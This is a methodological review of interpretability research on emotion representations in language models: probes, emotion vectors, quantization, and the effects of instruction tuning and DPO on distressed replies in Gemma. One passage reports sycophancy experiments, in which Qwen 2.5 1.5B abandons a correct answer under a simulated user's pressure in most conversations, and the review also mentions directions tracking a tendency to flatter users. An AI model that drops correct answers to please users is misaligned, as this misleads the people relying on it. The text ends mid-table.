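A language model that has just written a story has the same hidden states, apart from rounding, as one that reads the same prompt and story. Measuring a model as it reads and measuring it as it writes can therefore give different results only if the text, the prompt or the settings differ. The prompt may matter a great deal, because it specifies a particular emotion and attention can carry that information to every token of the story.

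### Separating text, settings and precision

Jeong's later study covered twelve small models, six base and six instruction-tuned. In it, Jeong tried to separate these influences in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each comparison uses two sets of emotion vectors from the same model. The table gives the rank correlation between the pairwise similarities of emotions in one set and those in the other, where 1 means that both sets put the pairs in the same order.

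| What differs between the two sets | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Given passages or the model's own stories | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings within the generation method | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, with the same generation settings | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Given passages in 16-bit or own stories in 8-bit | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Twenty emotions form 190 pairs, so the standard error is at least 0.07 and the values in the second row are indistinguishable from zero.

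The eight settings are the number of prompt templates (five or one), the number of stories (ten or one), whether the model always takes the most probable next token or draws at random, the maximum length (256 or 100 tokens), the token read, the layer, whether the prompt uses the chat format, and which average is subtracted. Jeong changed all eight together, so the result doesn't show which matter most. Jeong describes one side of this comparison as an 8-bit run in one place and as a 16-bit run in another. Only the 16-bit description fits the numbers, because an 8-bit run would make this row identical to the precision row.

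After this result, Jeong restricted the earlier claim. Generation had given better separation in one configuration, which does not make it superior in general.

The comparison in the first row is less controlled than Jeong suggests. The passages and the stories also differed in three of the eight settings: the token read, the layer and the average subtracted. The difference between 0.091 and 0.355 therefore cannot be attributed to the choice between given and generated text alone.

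Much of the disagreement in the second row could be due to chance. One side seems to use a single randomly sampled story for each emotion, and another sample with the same settings might have given quite different vectors. The other side used five templates and always took the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same story. There may therefore be only five different stories per emotion, however many the model wrote.

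Researchers can measure this kind of noise by splitting the texts at random into two halves and correlating the results. From this they estimate a reliability for each set of vectors, which is the correlation they would expect if they repeated the whole measurement with new texts. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, gives the standard formula for the effect on a comparison:

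observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of set 1 × reliability of set 2).

If both sets had a reliability of 0.3, even two identical arrangements of emotions would correlate at only about 0.3. Jeong doesn't report reliabilities for these runs.

The last row is the figure someone would get by comparing two published studies without matching their methods. Compared with the matched figure, it makes the change to 8-bit numbers look less harmful in Mistral and more harmful in Llama. Oddly, Mistral's 8-bit stories also agree better with the given passages than its 16-bit stories do. A noisy set of 16-bit story vectors would explain why both comparisons involving that set came out low.

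### What to subtract

The choice of average can be enough to rearrange the emotions. In the earlier example, the average hidden states were (3, 1) for joy, (−1, 2) for fear and (−2, 0) for sadness, and their grand mean was (0, 1). Suppose neutral texts have an average of (−5, 1). Subtracting that instead gives (8, 0) for joy, (4, 1) for fear and (3, −1) for sadness. The cosine similarities are then:

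| Pair | Minus the average of all emotions | Minus the neutral average |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and fear | −0.71 | 0.97 |
| Joy and sadness | −0.89 | 0.95 |
| Fear and sadness | 0.32 | 0.84 |

Fear and sadness are the most similar pair in one column and the least similar in the other, and the rank correlation between the columns is −0.5. The vectors in the second column all point in roughly the same direction because they contain the same large shift from neutral to emotional text.

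In the first study, Jeong subtracted the neutral average and found no negative similarity, even between opposites such as happy and sad. Jeong suggested that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence, but the subtraction alone could have produced the lack of negative similarity.

### Numerical precision

Models usually store each number in 16 bits. Converting to 8 bits, a form of quantization, saves memory but leaves only 256 possible levels. Jeong's correlations of 0.215 and 0.527 suggest that this conversion seriously disturbs the arrangement of emotions.

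Hollowell found that numerical precision had almost no effect on the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell computed the vectors from 40 stories for each of the 171 emotions, once in 16-bit and once in 32-bit format. The two versions of a vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99998, and the lowest was 0.9998. Running the 16-bit model on different hardware changed the vectors by about as much.

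Hollowell didn't test 8-bit numbers, so this isn't a direct contradiction. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) covers them, using vectors computed from pairs of contrasting texts. The 16-bit and 8-bit versions had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998, and even 4-bit versions stayed between 0.945 and 0.990.

The results probably differ because both of these studies ran the same texts at each precision, while Jeong's models wrote their own. A small rounding error can change which token is most probable, and after that the two stories diverge. The vectors then differ because the stories do, even if the change in precision doesn't affect how the model represents each emotion. Jeong could check this by running the 8-bit model on the stories that the 16-bit model wrote.

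Averaging over many stories reduces both kinds of error. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so five stories reduce it by a factor of about 2, 40 stories by 6 and 1,200 stories by 35. Only the rounding errors need to average out when the texts are fixed, but when the stories differ, the variation between them adds noise that five stories are too few to remove. The same problem occurs with single words. In *Emo-H2A* (2026), a study of a robot face driven by a language model, axes for valence, arousal and dominance were unstable when they came from only a few words and levelled off at about 50 words.

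Quantization detectably changes the hidden states. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier distinguished the states of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit models almost perfectly, except in the last third of the layers, where accuracy was lower but still above 80%. The models' emotion vectors can still be nearly identical, because subtracting an average removes any shift that affects all texts equally.

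### When hidden states crowd together

Hidden states often share a large component whatever the text, so they point in similar directions. Researchers call this anisotropy. Jeong measured it as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." The average ranged from 0.491 in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which was the outlier in the earlier comparison of models.

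Suppose two texts have the hidden states (100, 1) and (100, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, but after we subtract their average, (100, 0), they point in opposite directions. Subtraction solves the problem if the shared component is identical in every text. If it varies by even a few per cent, what remains of it can be larger than the emotional difference. Rounding errors are also larger near 100, where a standard 16-bit number can only change in steps of about 0.06. Jeong therefore leaves open how much of Gemma's extreme value is a numerical artefact.

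Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a constant from each model's table of emotion distances and dividing by the table's standard deviation. This cannot change the rank correlation with another model. For example, subtracting 0.84 from the similarities in the right-hand column above (0.97, 0.95 and 0.84) and dividing by 0.13 gives 1, 0.85 and 0. The order is the same, so the rank correlation with the other column is still −0.5. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation doesn't change either, because the covariance and the standard deviation scale by the same factor.

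A correction has to change the vectors before their similarities are computed. In the example, subtracting the average of all emotions instead of the neutral average brings the two columns into complete agreement. Another correction, which Jeong mentions but did not try, removes the directions that dominate all hidden states. Jeong recommends leaving the similarities as they are, reporting the anisotropy alongside them and distrusting comparisons where the anisotropy exceeds about 0.95. That threshold is a rule of thumb, since the two versions of Gemma-3 were the only models above it.

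Anisotropy is also a poor baseline for emotion vectors, because subtraction removes much of the shared component from those vectors, while the neutral sentences' states still contain it. In the first study, Jeong took the difference between 0.808 for neutral sentences and 0.357 for emotion vectors in SmolLM2 as evidence of real emotional structure. Subtracting the same average from both would give a fairer baseline.

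### What a flexible probe learns by itself

Part of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe rather than from the layer it reads. Suppose a layer stores separately whether a text contains "happy" (1) or "sad" (−1) and whether it contains "not" (1 or 0). The positive texts are then "happy" (1, 0) and "not sad" (−1, 1), and the negative texts are "not happy" (1, 1) and "sad" (−1, 0). No straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones, so a linear probe fails. A two-layer network can classify all four correctly by combining the two facts, even though the model has not yet combined them at that layer.

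Zhang and Zhong call their two-layer network a linear probe when they explain why the chat format improves accuracy. Studies with linear probes also found an early rise followed by a plateau, so the type of probe probably doesn't explain the general shape of their curve, though it could explain differences of a few points between layers.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an earlier language model, with probes that predict whether each word is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task, they gave every distinct word a random type that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The random types have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its type. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task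 minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was far better at memorising. On a harder task about sentence structure, the network was 3.3 points more accurate than the simpler probe, so flexible probes can sometimes detect information that simpler ones miss.

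Measuring selectivity also changed which of ELMo's two layers scored better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which would raise the probe's accuracy even if the layer doesn't represent parts of speech better. Emotion probes could have the same advantage in early layers when the texts contain emotion words.

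Low selectivity doesn't always result from the probe's own ability to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The control task is easier when the model preserves the identity of each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the hidden states, which accounts for both the probe's accuracy and the effort of learning.

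Control tasks, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as random labels for inputs, need some adaptation for emotion. The labels have to follow something that recurs across texts. If every text gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new texts, and even a very flexible one will score at chance. For a probe of whether a reasoning step can lead to the right answer, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one control that assigns random labels by position in the chain of reasoning and another that shuffles the real labels within each position. A researcher using the Claude stories could likewise give each of the 100 topics a random emotion and test the probe on new stories about the same topics. High accuracy would show that the probe can easily learn topics, which would matter for any data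 set where topic and emotion are correlated.

### Choosing the best layer

If a researcher tests every layer and reports the highest score, that score is too high on average. Suppose 30 layers all have a true accuracy of 75% and the test set has 100 texts. Each score then has a standard error of about 4 points, and the best of 30 independent scores would be around 84%. The bias is smaller in practice because all layers are tested on the same texts, but it can still make one layer look best when all are equally accurate.

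Choosing a layer by its accuracy on the test texts can inflate the reported accuracy. Zhang and Zhong describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the layer. With roughly 21,000 test texts and five depths, this should inflate their best accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The risk is much greater with Keeman's collections of 80 to 96 texts. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing each model's layer on separate validation texts. They considered the 25th percentile across emotions as well as the mean, so a layer could not be chosen for doing well on only a few emotions. Hollowell fixed the layer in advance, following the Claude study.

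Jeong's first study used the middle layer of every model, after testing four layers of SmolLM2. The average similarity was 0.357 at layer 12 of 24 and 0.407 at layer 18, but above 0.9 at layers 6 and 24. This test is weak support for using the middle layer in other models, because it covered only four layers of one model.

In the later study, Jeong subtracted the average of all emotions from each of the 21 emotion vectors, then chose the layer where the vectors had the lowest average cosine similarity. This average cannot fall below −1/20, or −0.05, for any 21 vectors. Because the subtraction makes the vectors add up to zero, they reach this minimum whenever they are all the same length, however well or badly the layer separates particular emotions. The criterion may therefore have selected layers with vectors of similar length. Accuracy on held-out texts would be a better criterion.

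### Making a new result comparable

A new study of emotion vectors should use a fixed, published set of texts. If the model being studied writes the texts, the researcher can save them and run the same ones through every other model or version. Results from fixed texts are highly reproducible. When Jeong ran the same passages through Llama 3.2 3B with two software libraries, the vectors from the two had a cosine similarity of 0.999998. A study should also state how it numbers the layers, because layer 11 in one of these libraries is layer 12 in the other.

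A study should also publish every setting, as Hollowell did in a table showing which choices came from the Claude study and which were Hollowell's own. To explain a disagreement with earlier work, a researcher would first repeat the earlier settings exactly and then change them one at a time. Each comparison needs a split-half reliability, because a correlation of 0.2 between two measurements means little if repeating the same measurement gives a correlation of only 0.3.

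Researchers who use probes should at least train a linear probe alongside any more flexible one and run the same control task at every layer. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the two kinds of probe gave similar results on some models, and the more flexible one was less accurate on others. Researchers should choose the layer on validation texts and publish the scores for all layers, so that readers can see whether the best layer scores clearly higher than its neighbours.

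## What instruction tuning and other fine-tuning change

After its first training, a base model can only continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on example conversations and then on judgements about which of several replies is best. They or their customers may later fine-tune the assistant on narrower material, such as counselling sessions. Each round of training changes the weights that produce the hidden states, so a probe or emotion vector made beforehand may no longer fit the model.

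### Four kinds of change

Training can change how well emotion can be decoded, how the emotions are arranged, how strongly a text activates each emotion vector, and which emotions the model writes. Any of these can change while others stay the same. In the earlier two-number example, the grand mean was (0, 1), and the emotion vectors were (3, 0) for joy, (−1, 1) for fear and (−2, −1) for sadness.

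Suppose training adds (−2, −1) to every hidden state. The grand mean moves by the same amount, so subtracting it gives the same three vectors, and a newly trained probe is as accurate as before. But a researcher who still subtracts the old grand mean will record a sharp rise in sadness. A neutral text moves from (0, 1) to (−2, 0), and subtracting the old grand mean from its new position gives (−2, −1), which is the sadness vector.

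Suppose instead that training rotates all the emotion vectors by a quarter turn, to (0, 3) for joy, (−1, −1) for fear and (1, −2) for sadness. The distances between emotions stay the same, and a new probe again works as well as before. But the old joy vector now gives its highest reading for sadness.

The result of comparing a model before and after training depends on whether the researcher reuses the old emotion vectors or computes new ones. Neither method shows what the model will write, because later layers can use the same information differently.

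### How well emotion can be decoded

Zhang and Zhong trained probes on the final layer of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They gave the tuned models each text twice, once as bare text and once in the chat format, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

| Model | Base | Tuned, bare text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 69.08% | 70.37% | 71.70% |
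| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.13% | 73.37% | 75.07% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.89% | 75.12% | 78.68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.73% | 76.51% | 80.58% |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 73.47% | 71.68% | 73.97% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 75.53% | 71.45% | 76.68% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 76.13% | 73.67% | 77.22% |

The paper concludes that tuning sharpens the representation of emotion, and reports that the tuned models beat the base models even on bare text. On bare text, however, only the Qwen models improve. Accuracy rises by 0.2 to 1.3 points in the four Qwen models and falls by 1.8 to 4.1 points in the three LLaMA models. The standard error of a difference is about 0.4 points, so the smallest Qwen gain could be due to chance, but the LLaMA losses are too large for that.

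The chat format then adds 1.3 to 5.2 points. In the Qwen models, it accounts for between half and nearly nine tenths of the total gain over the base model. In the LLaMA models, it more than makes up for the loss.

Zhang and Zhong suggest that the chat markers help to organise the final hidden state. The chat format also gives every text the same last token, whereas bare texts end in many different words and punctuation marks, which add variation unrelated to emotion. A base model might also benefit from this format, but Zhang and Zhong do not report results for base models with it, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from training and how much from formatting. The LLaMA losses are also ambiguous, since a tuned model rarely receives a message without chat markers and may process it less well for that reason alone.

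Keeman's study avoids this problem by giving base and tuned models the same question-and-answer format. On the vignettes without emotion words, the base version scored slightly higher in all three pairs, but the differences were at most 0.021, small enough to be chance. The tuned versions separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly one or two layers earlier, but three pairs are too few to establish such a small shift.

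Keeman predicted that base models would already encode emotion, based on a theory that models learn to simulate many kinds of people during pretraining, before developers shape one of them into an assistant. The base models' high scores on the vignettes fit this prediction well.

Results for pain are similar. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed a pain direction in 25 models and used it to separate painful sentences from matched controls, according to *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026). The AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00 in every model, and about equally high in base and tuned versions.

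### The arrangement of emotions in Gemma 2

Hollowell's study of a single base model could not separate the effect of tuning from other differences between Gemma and Claude. The new study separates them by comparing the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). All six models read the stories from the earlier study as bare text, and Hollowell computed new emotion vectors for each model.

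Before collecting the data, Hollowell decided to count a difference as a change only if it was at least 0.15 for correlations with human ratings, or at least one percentage point for a component's share of the variation. The table gives the base version's value first and then the tuned version's, both from about two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Gemma 2 | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation | Share of second component |
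|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.711 → 0.764 | 0.499 → 0.363 | 12.75% → 12.66% |
| 9B | 0.715 → 0.777 | 0.577 → 0.554 | 13.93% → 13.57% |
| 27B | 0.720 → 0.772 | 0.668 → 0.578 | 13.38% → 12.85% |

None of these differences reaches its threshold, so by the standard set in advance, tuning leaves the arrangement unchanged. However, tuning raises the valence correlation by 0.05 to 0.06 at every size, more than ten times the change that resampling the stories would produce. It is unknown whether the rise would hold for emotions other than the 45 with human ratings.

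The drop in the arousal correlation, which Hollowell had not predicted, depends heavily on the layer. Two-thirds of 26 layers is 17.33, so Hollowell used layer 17 for the 2B models and repeated some tests at layer 18. In the base version, the correlation rises from 0.499 at layer 17 to 0.656 at layer 18, a larger change than tuning makes in any of the three models in the main tests. Hollowell's figures for layer 18 imply a correlation of about 0.46 in the tuned version, so the drop there would be about 0.20, which is above the threshold. Hollowell's test requires the average over the three model sizes, which would still be only about 0.10.

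Hollowell also compared the full tables of cosine similarities between the 171 emotions. Agreement ranged from 0.992 to 0.996, where 1 means identical tables, across three comparisons between base and tuned versions and six between model sizes. When Hollowell resampled the stories for a single model, two samples agreed at 0.9976 or better 95% of the time, so the differences between models are real but very small. Hollowell had expected tuning to change the arrangement of emotions less than changing the model's size would, but the results did not confirm this.

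Some of this agreement comes from the stories, because both versions of a model process the same texts and stories about similar emotions share many words. In a related test, Hollowell computed the vectors for two models from stories on different topics and tried to match up their emotions. Simple word counts, without any language model, matched about 88% of the emotions correctly. Because vocabulary can affect the measure this strongly, it may miss changes in how a model interprets an ambiguous sentence.

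The difference between base and tuned versions grows from the first third of the network to the last at every model size, although in the 27B models the late increase depends on the final layer alone. Tuning also moves some emotions much more than others. In both the base and tuned 27B models, emotion vectors become readable as words at layer 23.

### The arrangement in other model families

Jeong also compared the base version of each of the six small models with its tuned version, using the same rank correlation. For five of the models, the results were:

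- Mistral 7B: 0.985
- Qwen 2.5 1.5B: 0.975
- Llama 3.1 8B: 0.950
- SmolLM2 1.7B: 0.922
- Llama 3.2 3B: 0.918

Most of these correlations are higher than any between tuned versions of different models. The result for Llama 3.2 is less clear, because its tuned version resembles the tuned Llama 3.1 (0.919) as closely as its own base version. Jeong selected the same layer before and after tuning in every model except SmolLM2, where the selection moved from layer 13 to layer 11.

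In the sixth model, Gemma-3 1B, the correlation was only 0.190. Jeong suggests that tuning reorganises emotion only in models whose base version hasn't yet organised it. The selected layer was 9 in the base version and 15 in the tuned version, and the spread of the similarities between emotions fell from 0.333 to 0.165. When Jeong added emotion vectors to the hidden states, the base version wrote nothing or repeated a single word, whereas the tuned version wrote coherent emotional text at low strengths.

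The evidence for this hypothesis, which Jeong bases on one model, is weak. Cosine comparisons are unreliable in the base version of this model (see the discussion of anisotropy), so we would expect a low correlation whatever tuning did. The halved spread is also hard to interpret. In the methods section, Jeong treats a large spread as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions well, and the base version has the largest spread of all twelve. By that definition, tuning made the emotions less distinct. A first check would be to recompute the base version's hidden states at higher precision.

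*Emotions Where Art Thou* included base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2. Hollowell calls its results mixed. Tuning largely preserved the order of emotions along the main components. On human-written texts, the tuned models reproduced the overall positions of the emotions more closely than the base models did, but distorted the distances between neighbouring emotions more.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), cited in Hollowell's earlier paper on Gemma 2 27B, found a valence axis related to welfare in Qwen3-4B-Base, before any instruction tuning. Their title, *How's It Going? Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Functional Welfare Axis*, suggests that later training uses an existing axis. That would fit the small changes in Gemma 2.

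Models with similar emotion arrangements can still behave very differently. Jeong gave models a factual question and then had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer for five turns. Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned its correct answer in eight of ten such conversations and Llama 3.2 3B in two of ten, although the two models' emotion tables correlate at 0.81, about average for different models. Giving in to pressure is not clearly an emotional behaviour, so this difference may not extend to emotional behaviour.

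### How strongly emotion vectors activate

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, using the same emotion vectors for both. Hollowell describes the activation patterns as largely preserved, with a shift that was consistent across contexts.

Using fixed vectors measures both versions on the same scale, but it assumes that each vector still means the same thing after training. Hollowell objects that the comparison did not test this assumption. If training had rotated the emotion directions, as in the second example above, the old vectors would give misleading readings.

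Hollowell's later results make a wholesale change less likely, at least in Gemma 2, but agreement between similarity tables can't rule out such a rotation. One could check the fixed vectors by computing new ones in the tuned model and measuring the cosine similarity between each emotion's old and new vectors.

Even if the vectors have not moved, a shift that is the same in every context can have several causes. Training may have changed the emotion the model prepares to express, made its replies more formal in a way that overlaps with some emotion vectors, or added something unrelated to emotion to every hidden state, as in the first example. Projecting the hidden states for the same texts onto random directions would show how large a shift to expect from general changes in those states.

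Hollowell also ran neutral dialogues through the Gemma 2 models. The emotion vectors' overall activation profiles were similar before and after tuning, although the finer differences between emotions did not carry over in the 9B model.

### Distress in the replies of tuned Gemma

A model's writing can change much more than these internal measures suggest. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the most negative expression in each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a complete breakdown). Scores of 5 or more counted as high frustration.

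After seven rejections, more than 70% of the conversations with the tuned Gemma-3 27B showed high frustration. Google's Gemini models also scored high, while models from other developers stayed below 1%. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth. Its most extreme replies degenerated into apologies, capital letters and rows of sad faces.

In one control, the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer, and frustration stayed flat. In another, the user still rejected the answers but the model could not see its earlier replies. Only about 14% of replies then reached high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% normally. Much of the rise therefore comes from the model reading its own frustrated text.

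To find out whether instruction tuning causes this, Soligo and colleagues compared tuned models with base models. Base models are not trained to answer a user, so the researchers gave both kinds the opening of a reply to continue. They took the openings from 20 frustrated replies by tuned Gemma, ten to puzzles and ten to ordinary questions. They cut each puzzle reply at two points, 20 tokens from its start and where the first emotional expression appeared, and cut the replies to ordinary questions only at the second point. Claude then paraphrased each opening to reduce the influence of Gemma's style. Base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 50 continuations of every opening, and the judge rated only the new text.

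The base models behaved roughly similarly on the puzzles, with average scores of at most 1.5. On ordinary questions, high frustration appeared in 14% of continuations by OLMo, 8% by Gemma and 5% by Qwen. Tuning increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the fragment was only 20 tokens long and still neutral, tuned Gemma reached high frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for base Gemma and 0% for tuned Qwen and OLMo.

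This is good evidence that Gemma's extra distress arises after pretraining, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 6% and 2% come from 500 continuations each, all based on the same ten conversations. The design may also favour the result, because tuned Gemma wrote every original reply and the researchers paraphrased only the last, unfinished one. Starting from replies written by Qwen or OLMo as well would test this. Google has not published the details of Gemma's tuning, so Soligo and colleagues could not determine which part of it caused the distress.

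### A remedy for distress

Soligo and colleagues first tried adding reassurance to the prompts, such as telling the model that it does not take difficult puzzles personally. This lowered the average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still showed high frustration. They used the calmest of these replies as training data, after removing the reassurance from the prompts.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example replies. Training on 650 calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary ones, did not reduce frustration. Another set, written in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it. Both sets made the model's answers longer. On puzzles with hostile or disappointed feedback, for example, the average length rose from 447 words to 836 with the first set and 1,074 with the second. Soligo and colleagues suspect that longer replies give the model more opportunity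 to express emotion.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) worked much better. It trains on pairs of replies to the same conversation, here a calm one, c, and a frustrated one, f. Let p be the probability the model now gives a reply and p₀ the probability it gave before training. DPO reduces the quantity

−log σ(β [log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(f)/p₀(f))]),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1 in this case. The quantity falls as the calm reply becomes more likely relative to the frustrated one. Supervised fine-tuning only rewards the calm examples, whereas DPO also trains the model away from the frustrated ones.

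Training on only 280 pairs, all from number puzzles, reduced the share of replies with high frustration from 35% to 0.3% on average, even though two thirds of the frustrated examples had a score of just 3. Frustration also fell on the ordinary questions, which were not in the training data. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not drop.

The ratings are imperfect. One calm example with a score of 0 contains the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rated 260 replies, and its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.79. Errors of this size cannot explain a fall from 35% to 0.3%, but they make small differences between models less certain.

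The training prevents frustration from building up but doesn't help the model recover from it. When Soligo and colleagues started the trained model from the middle of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, less than for the original tuned Gemma and about the same as for the base model.

### Whether the remedy changes the model internally

A model trained to write calmly might still represent the same frustration without showing it. Soligo and colleagues tested this in two ways.

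In the first test, they restricted the training to certain layers. They had used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the correction is a product BA of two narrow matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. Corrections only from layer 40 onwards did little to reduce distress, whereas corrections to layers 25–30 or 30–35 alone worked almost as well as corrections to every layer. This suggests that the training did more than filter emotional words just before the output, since such a filter would not need these central layers.

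In the second test, they measured emotion inside the model with a version of the logit lens. They sorted about 1,200 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary into Ekman's six emotions. At each layer, they compared each emotional token's score with its usual level in 500 ordinary conversations, and averaged the differences for each emotion. For whole conversations, they also removed the variation shared with randomly chosen tokens, because all the scores tended to rise and fall together.

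Both versions of the model read the same frustrated replies, which rules out calmer replies as the reason for the retrained model's lower readings. Across the 12 conversations, the negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above their usual level before DPO and about 0.5 after it. In the original model, these emotions were already elevated in the central layers before the first emotional expression appeared.

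Soligo and colleagues conclude that the training suppresses internal emotion as well as its expression. The results rule out a simple filter at the end of the network, but the second test is too closely tied to expression to establish this conclusion. It measures how strongly a hidden state favours emotional words, and DPO trained the model not to write such words. The score would fall even if the model still represented the frustration in a form that did not favour those words. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect, because researchers could check a reading only against the tone of the text.

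The layer test is similarly limited, because a correction in the central layers could change either how the model represents its repeated failure or how it plans to respond. Computing emotion vectors from stories before and after the training would help distinguish these possibilities, because the stories convey emotion without naming it and are unrelated to puzzles.

### Testing a narrow fine-tune

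Hollowell notes that Wang and colleagues (2025) list the stability of emotion vectors under fine-tuning as an open question. There is some reason to expect the vectors to remain stable. Keeman reports that Chen and colleagues found directions for character traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user, that tracked changes in a model's personality after fine-tuning. But emotion vectors could behave differently, particularly when the new training data are emotional.

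A good test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on counselling conversations and another on the same amount of technical support data, using the same method and repeating each run with several random seeds. The technical support copy would serve as a control for changes that occur with any fine-tuning. The researcher would then run all versions on the same emotional stories and matched neutral texts.

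Both copies start from the same weights, so their hidden states have the same number of dimensions and initially the same coordinates. The researcher could therefore compare old and new vectors directly at every layer, which is not possible between, say, Llama and Qwen. To get a baseline for noise, the researcher could split the stories in half and compute vectors from each half in the unchanged model. If the old and new vectors for fear are less similar than the fear vectors from the two halves, the direction has moved.

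The researcher would also test the old probe on the new hidden states and train a new probe on them. If only the new probe worked, the information would still be there, but in a different form. To measure activation, the researcher would need to take readings for the same user messages along the old vectors, the new vectors and random directions. If the "sad" reading rose for every message, including requests for a recipe, that would suggest a general shift, whereas a rise only for messages about loss would suggest that the training had changed how the model responds to grief.

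Finally, each version would answer the same messages, and people or a model from another family would judge the emotion in the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If the replies became much warmer while all the internal measures stayed within the noise, the training would have changed mainly how the model uses emotional information it already had. To study reinforcement learning, the researcher could repeat the experiment with two rewards, one for sympathetic replies and one for correct answers, and save the model at several points to see whether the vectors or the replies change first.

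## How long emotion persists as the text continues

Suppose the chatbot from the parcel example has written two hundred tokens of its reply, and a probe on its hidden states still identifies the customer's anger. This could happen in three ways. The model may keep the anger readable in the hidden state of every token it writes. It may store the anger at the tokens of the customer's message and retrieve it by attention only where it is relevant. Or the probe may be detecting the content of the reply itself, such as an apology and a refund form, which rarely follow a cheerful message.

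### How an emotion can reach a later token

Information about the customer's anger can reach a token of the reply in two ways. It can enter the token's hidden state through attention, or it can influence which token the model chooses, because an angry message makes "sorry" more likely.

For attention, each head computes three lists of numbers from every token's hidden state, called a query, a key and a value. The weight that token t gives to an earlier token s depends on how well the query of t matches the key of s:

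weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / sum over all tokens u up to t of exp(q_t · k_u / √d),

where d is the length of the query. The values are what the head adds up with these weights. The model saves the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

Suppose the value for "broken" has 10 units along an anger direction. The word "the" in the reply might give "broken" a weight of 0.01 and receive 0.1 units from it, while a word that begins an apology might give it a weight of 0.6 and receive 6 units. A probe would then find anger at the start of the apology and hardly any at "the", although the stored value is the same.

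In ordinary use, the text determines both the cache and the hidden states, so it also determines any emotion that persists in them. It remains open which earlier words the signal comes from and at which later tokens a probe can read it.

### Replies of up to 512 tokens

Zhang and Zhong measured persistence in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. They had the models reply to messages from the test set, then trained a probe to predict the emotion of the user's message from hidden states at random positions in the reply. The probe also received a learned vector for the token's position, which lets a single probe use different cues early and late in a reply. They trained the probe on positions up to 512 and tested it on positions 0 to 400.

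The original emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner. Disgust also faded quickly, although it was very close to anger in the researchers' map of the final-layer probe's outputs. Zhang and Zhong suggest that an assistant with a professional manner stays calming or sympathetic for a long time after a negative message, but briefly acknowledges good news before returning to neutral.

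The experiment cannot separate the three possibilities because this explanation concerns the wording of the reply. If sympathetic phrases appear throughout the reply to a frightened message, the probe can predict fear from those phrases at any position, whether or not attention still retrieves anything from the message.

Two controls would help, and Zhang and Zhong report neither. The first is a probe that has only the reply's text, for example as word counts, or as hidden states from a run without the user's message. If it did equally well at token 300, the words of the reply would be enough to explain the result. The second is to place the same reply after different messages and compare the hidden states at the same word. Any difference must then come from the message. The three explanations predict different results:

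| Explanation | Reply without the message | Same reply after another message, at an ordinary word | Same reply after another message, at a word that refers to the event |
|---|---|---|---|
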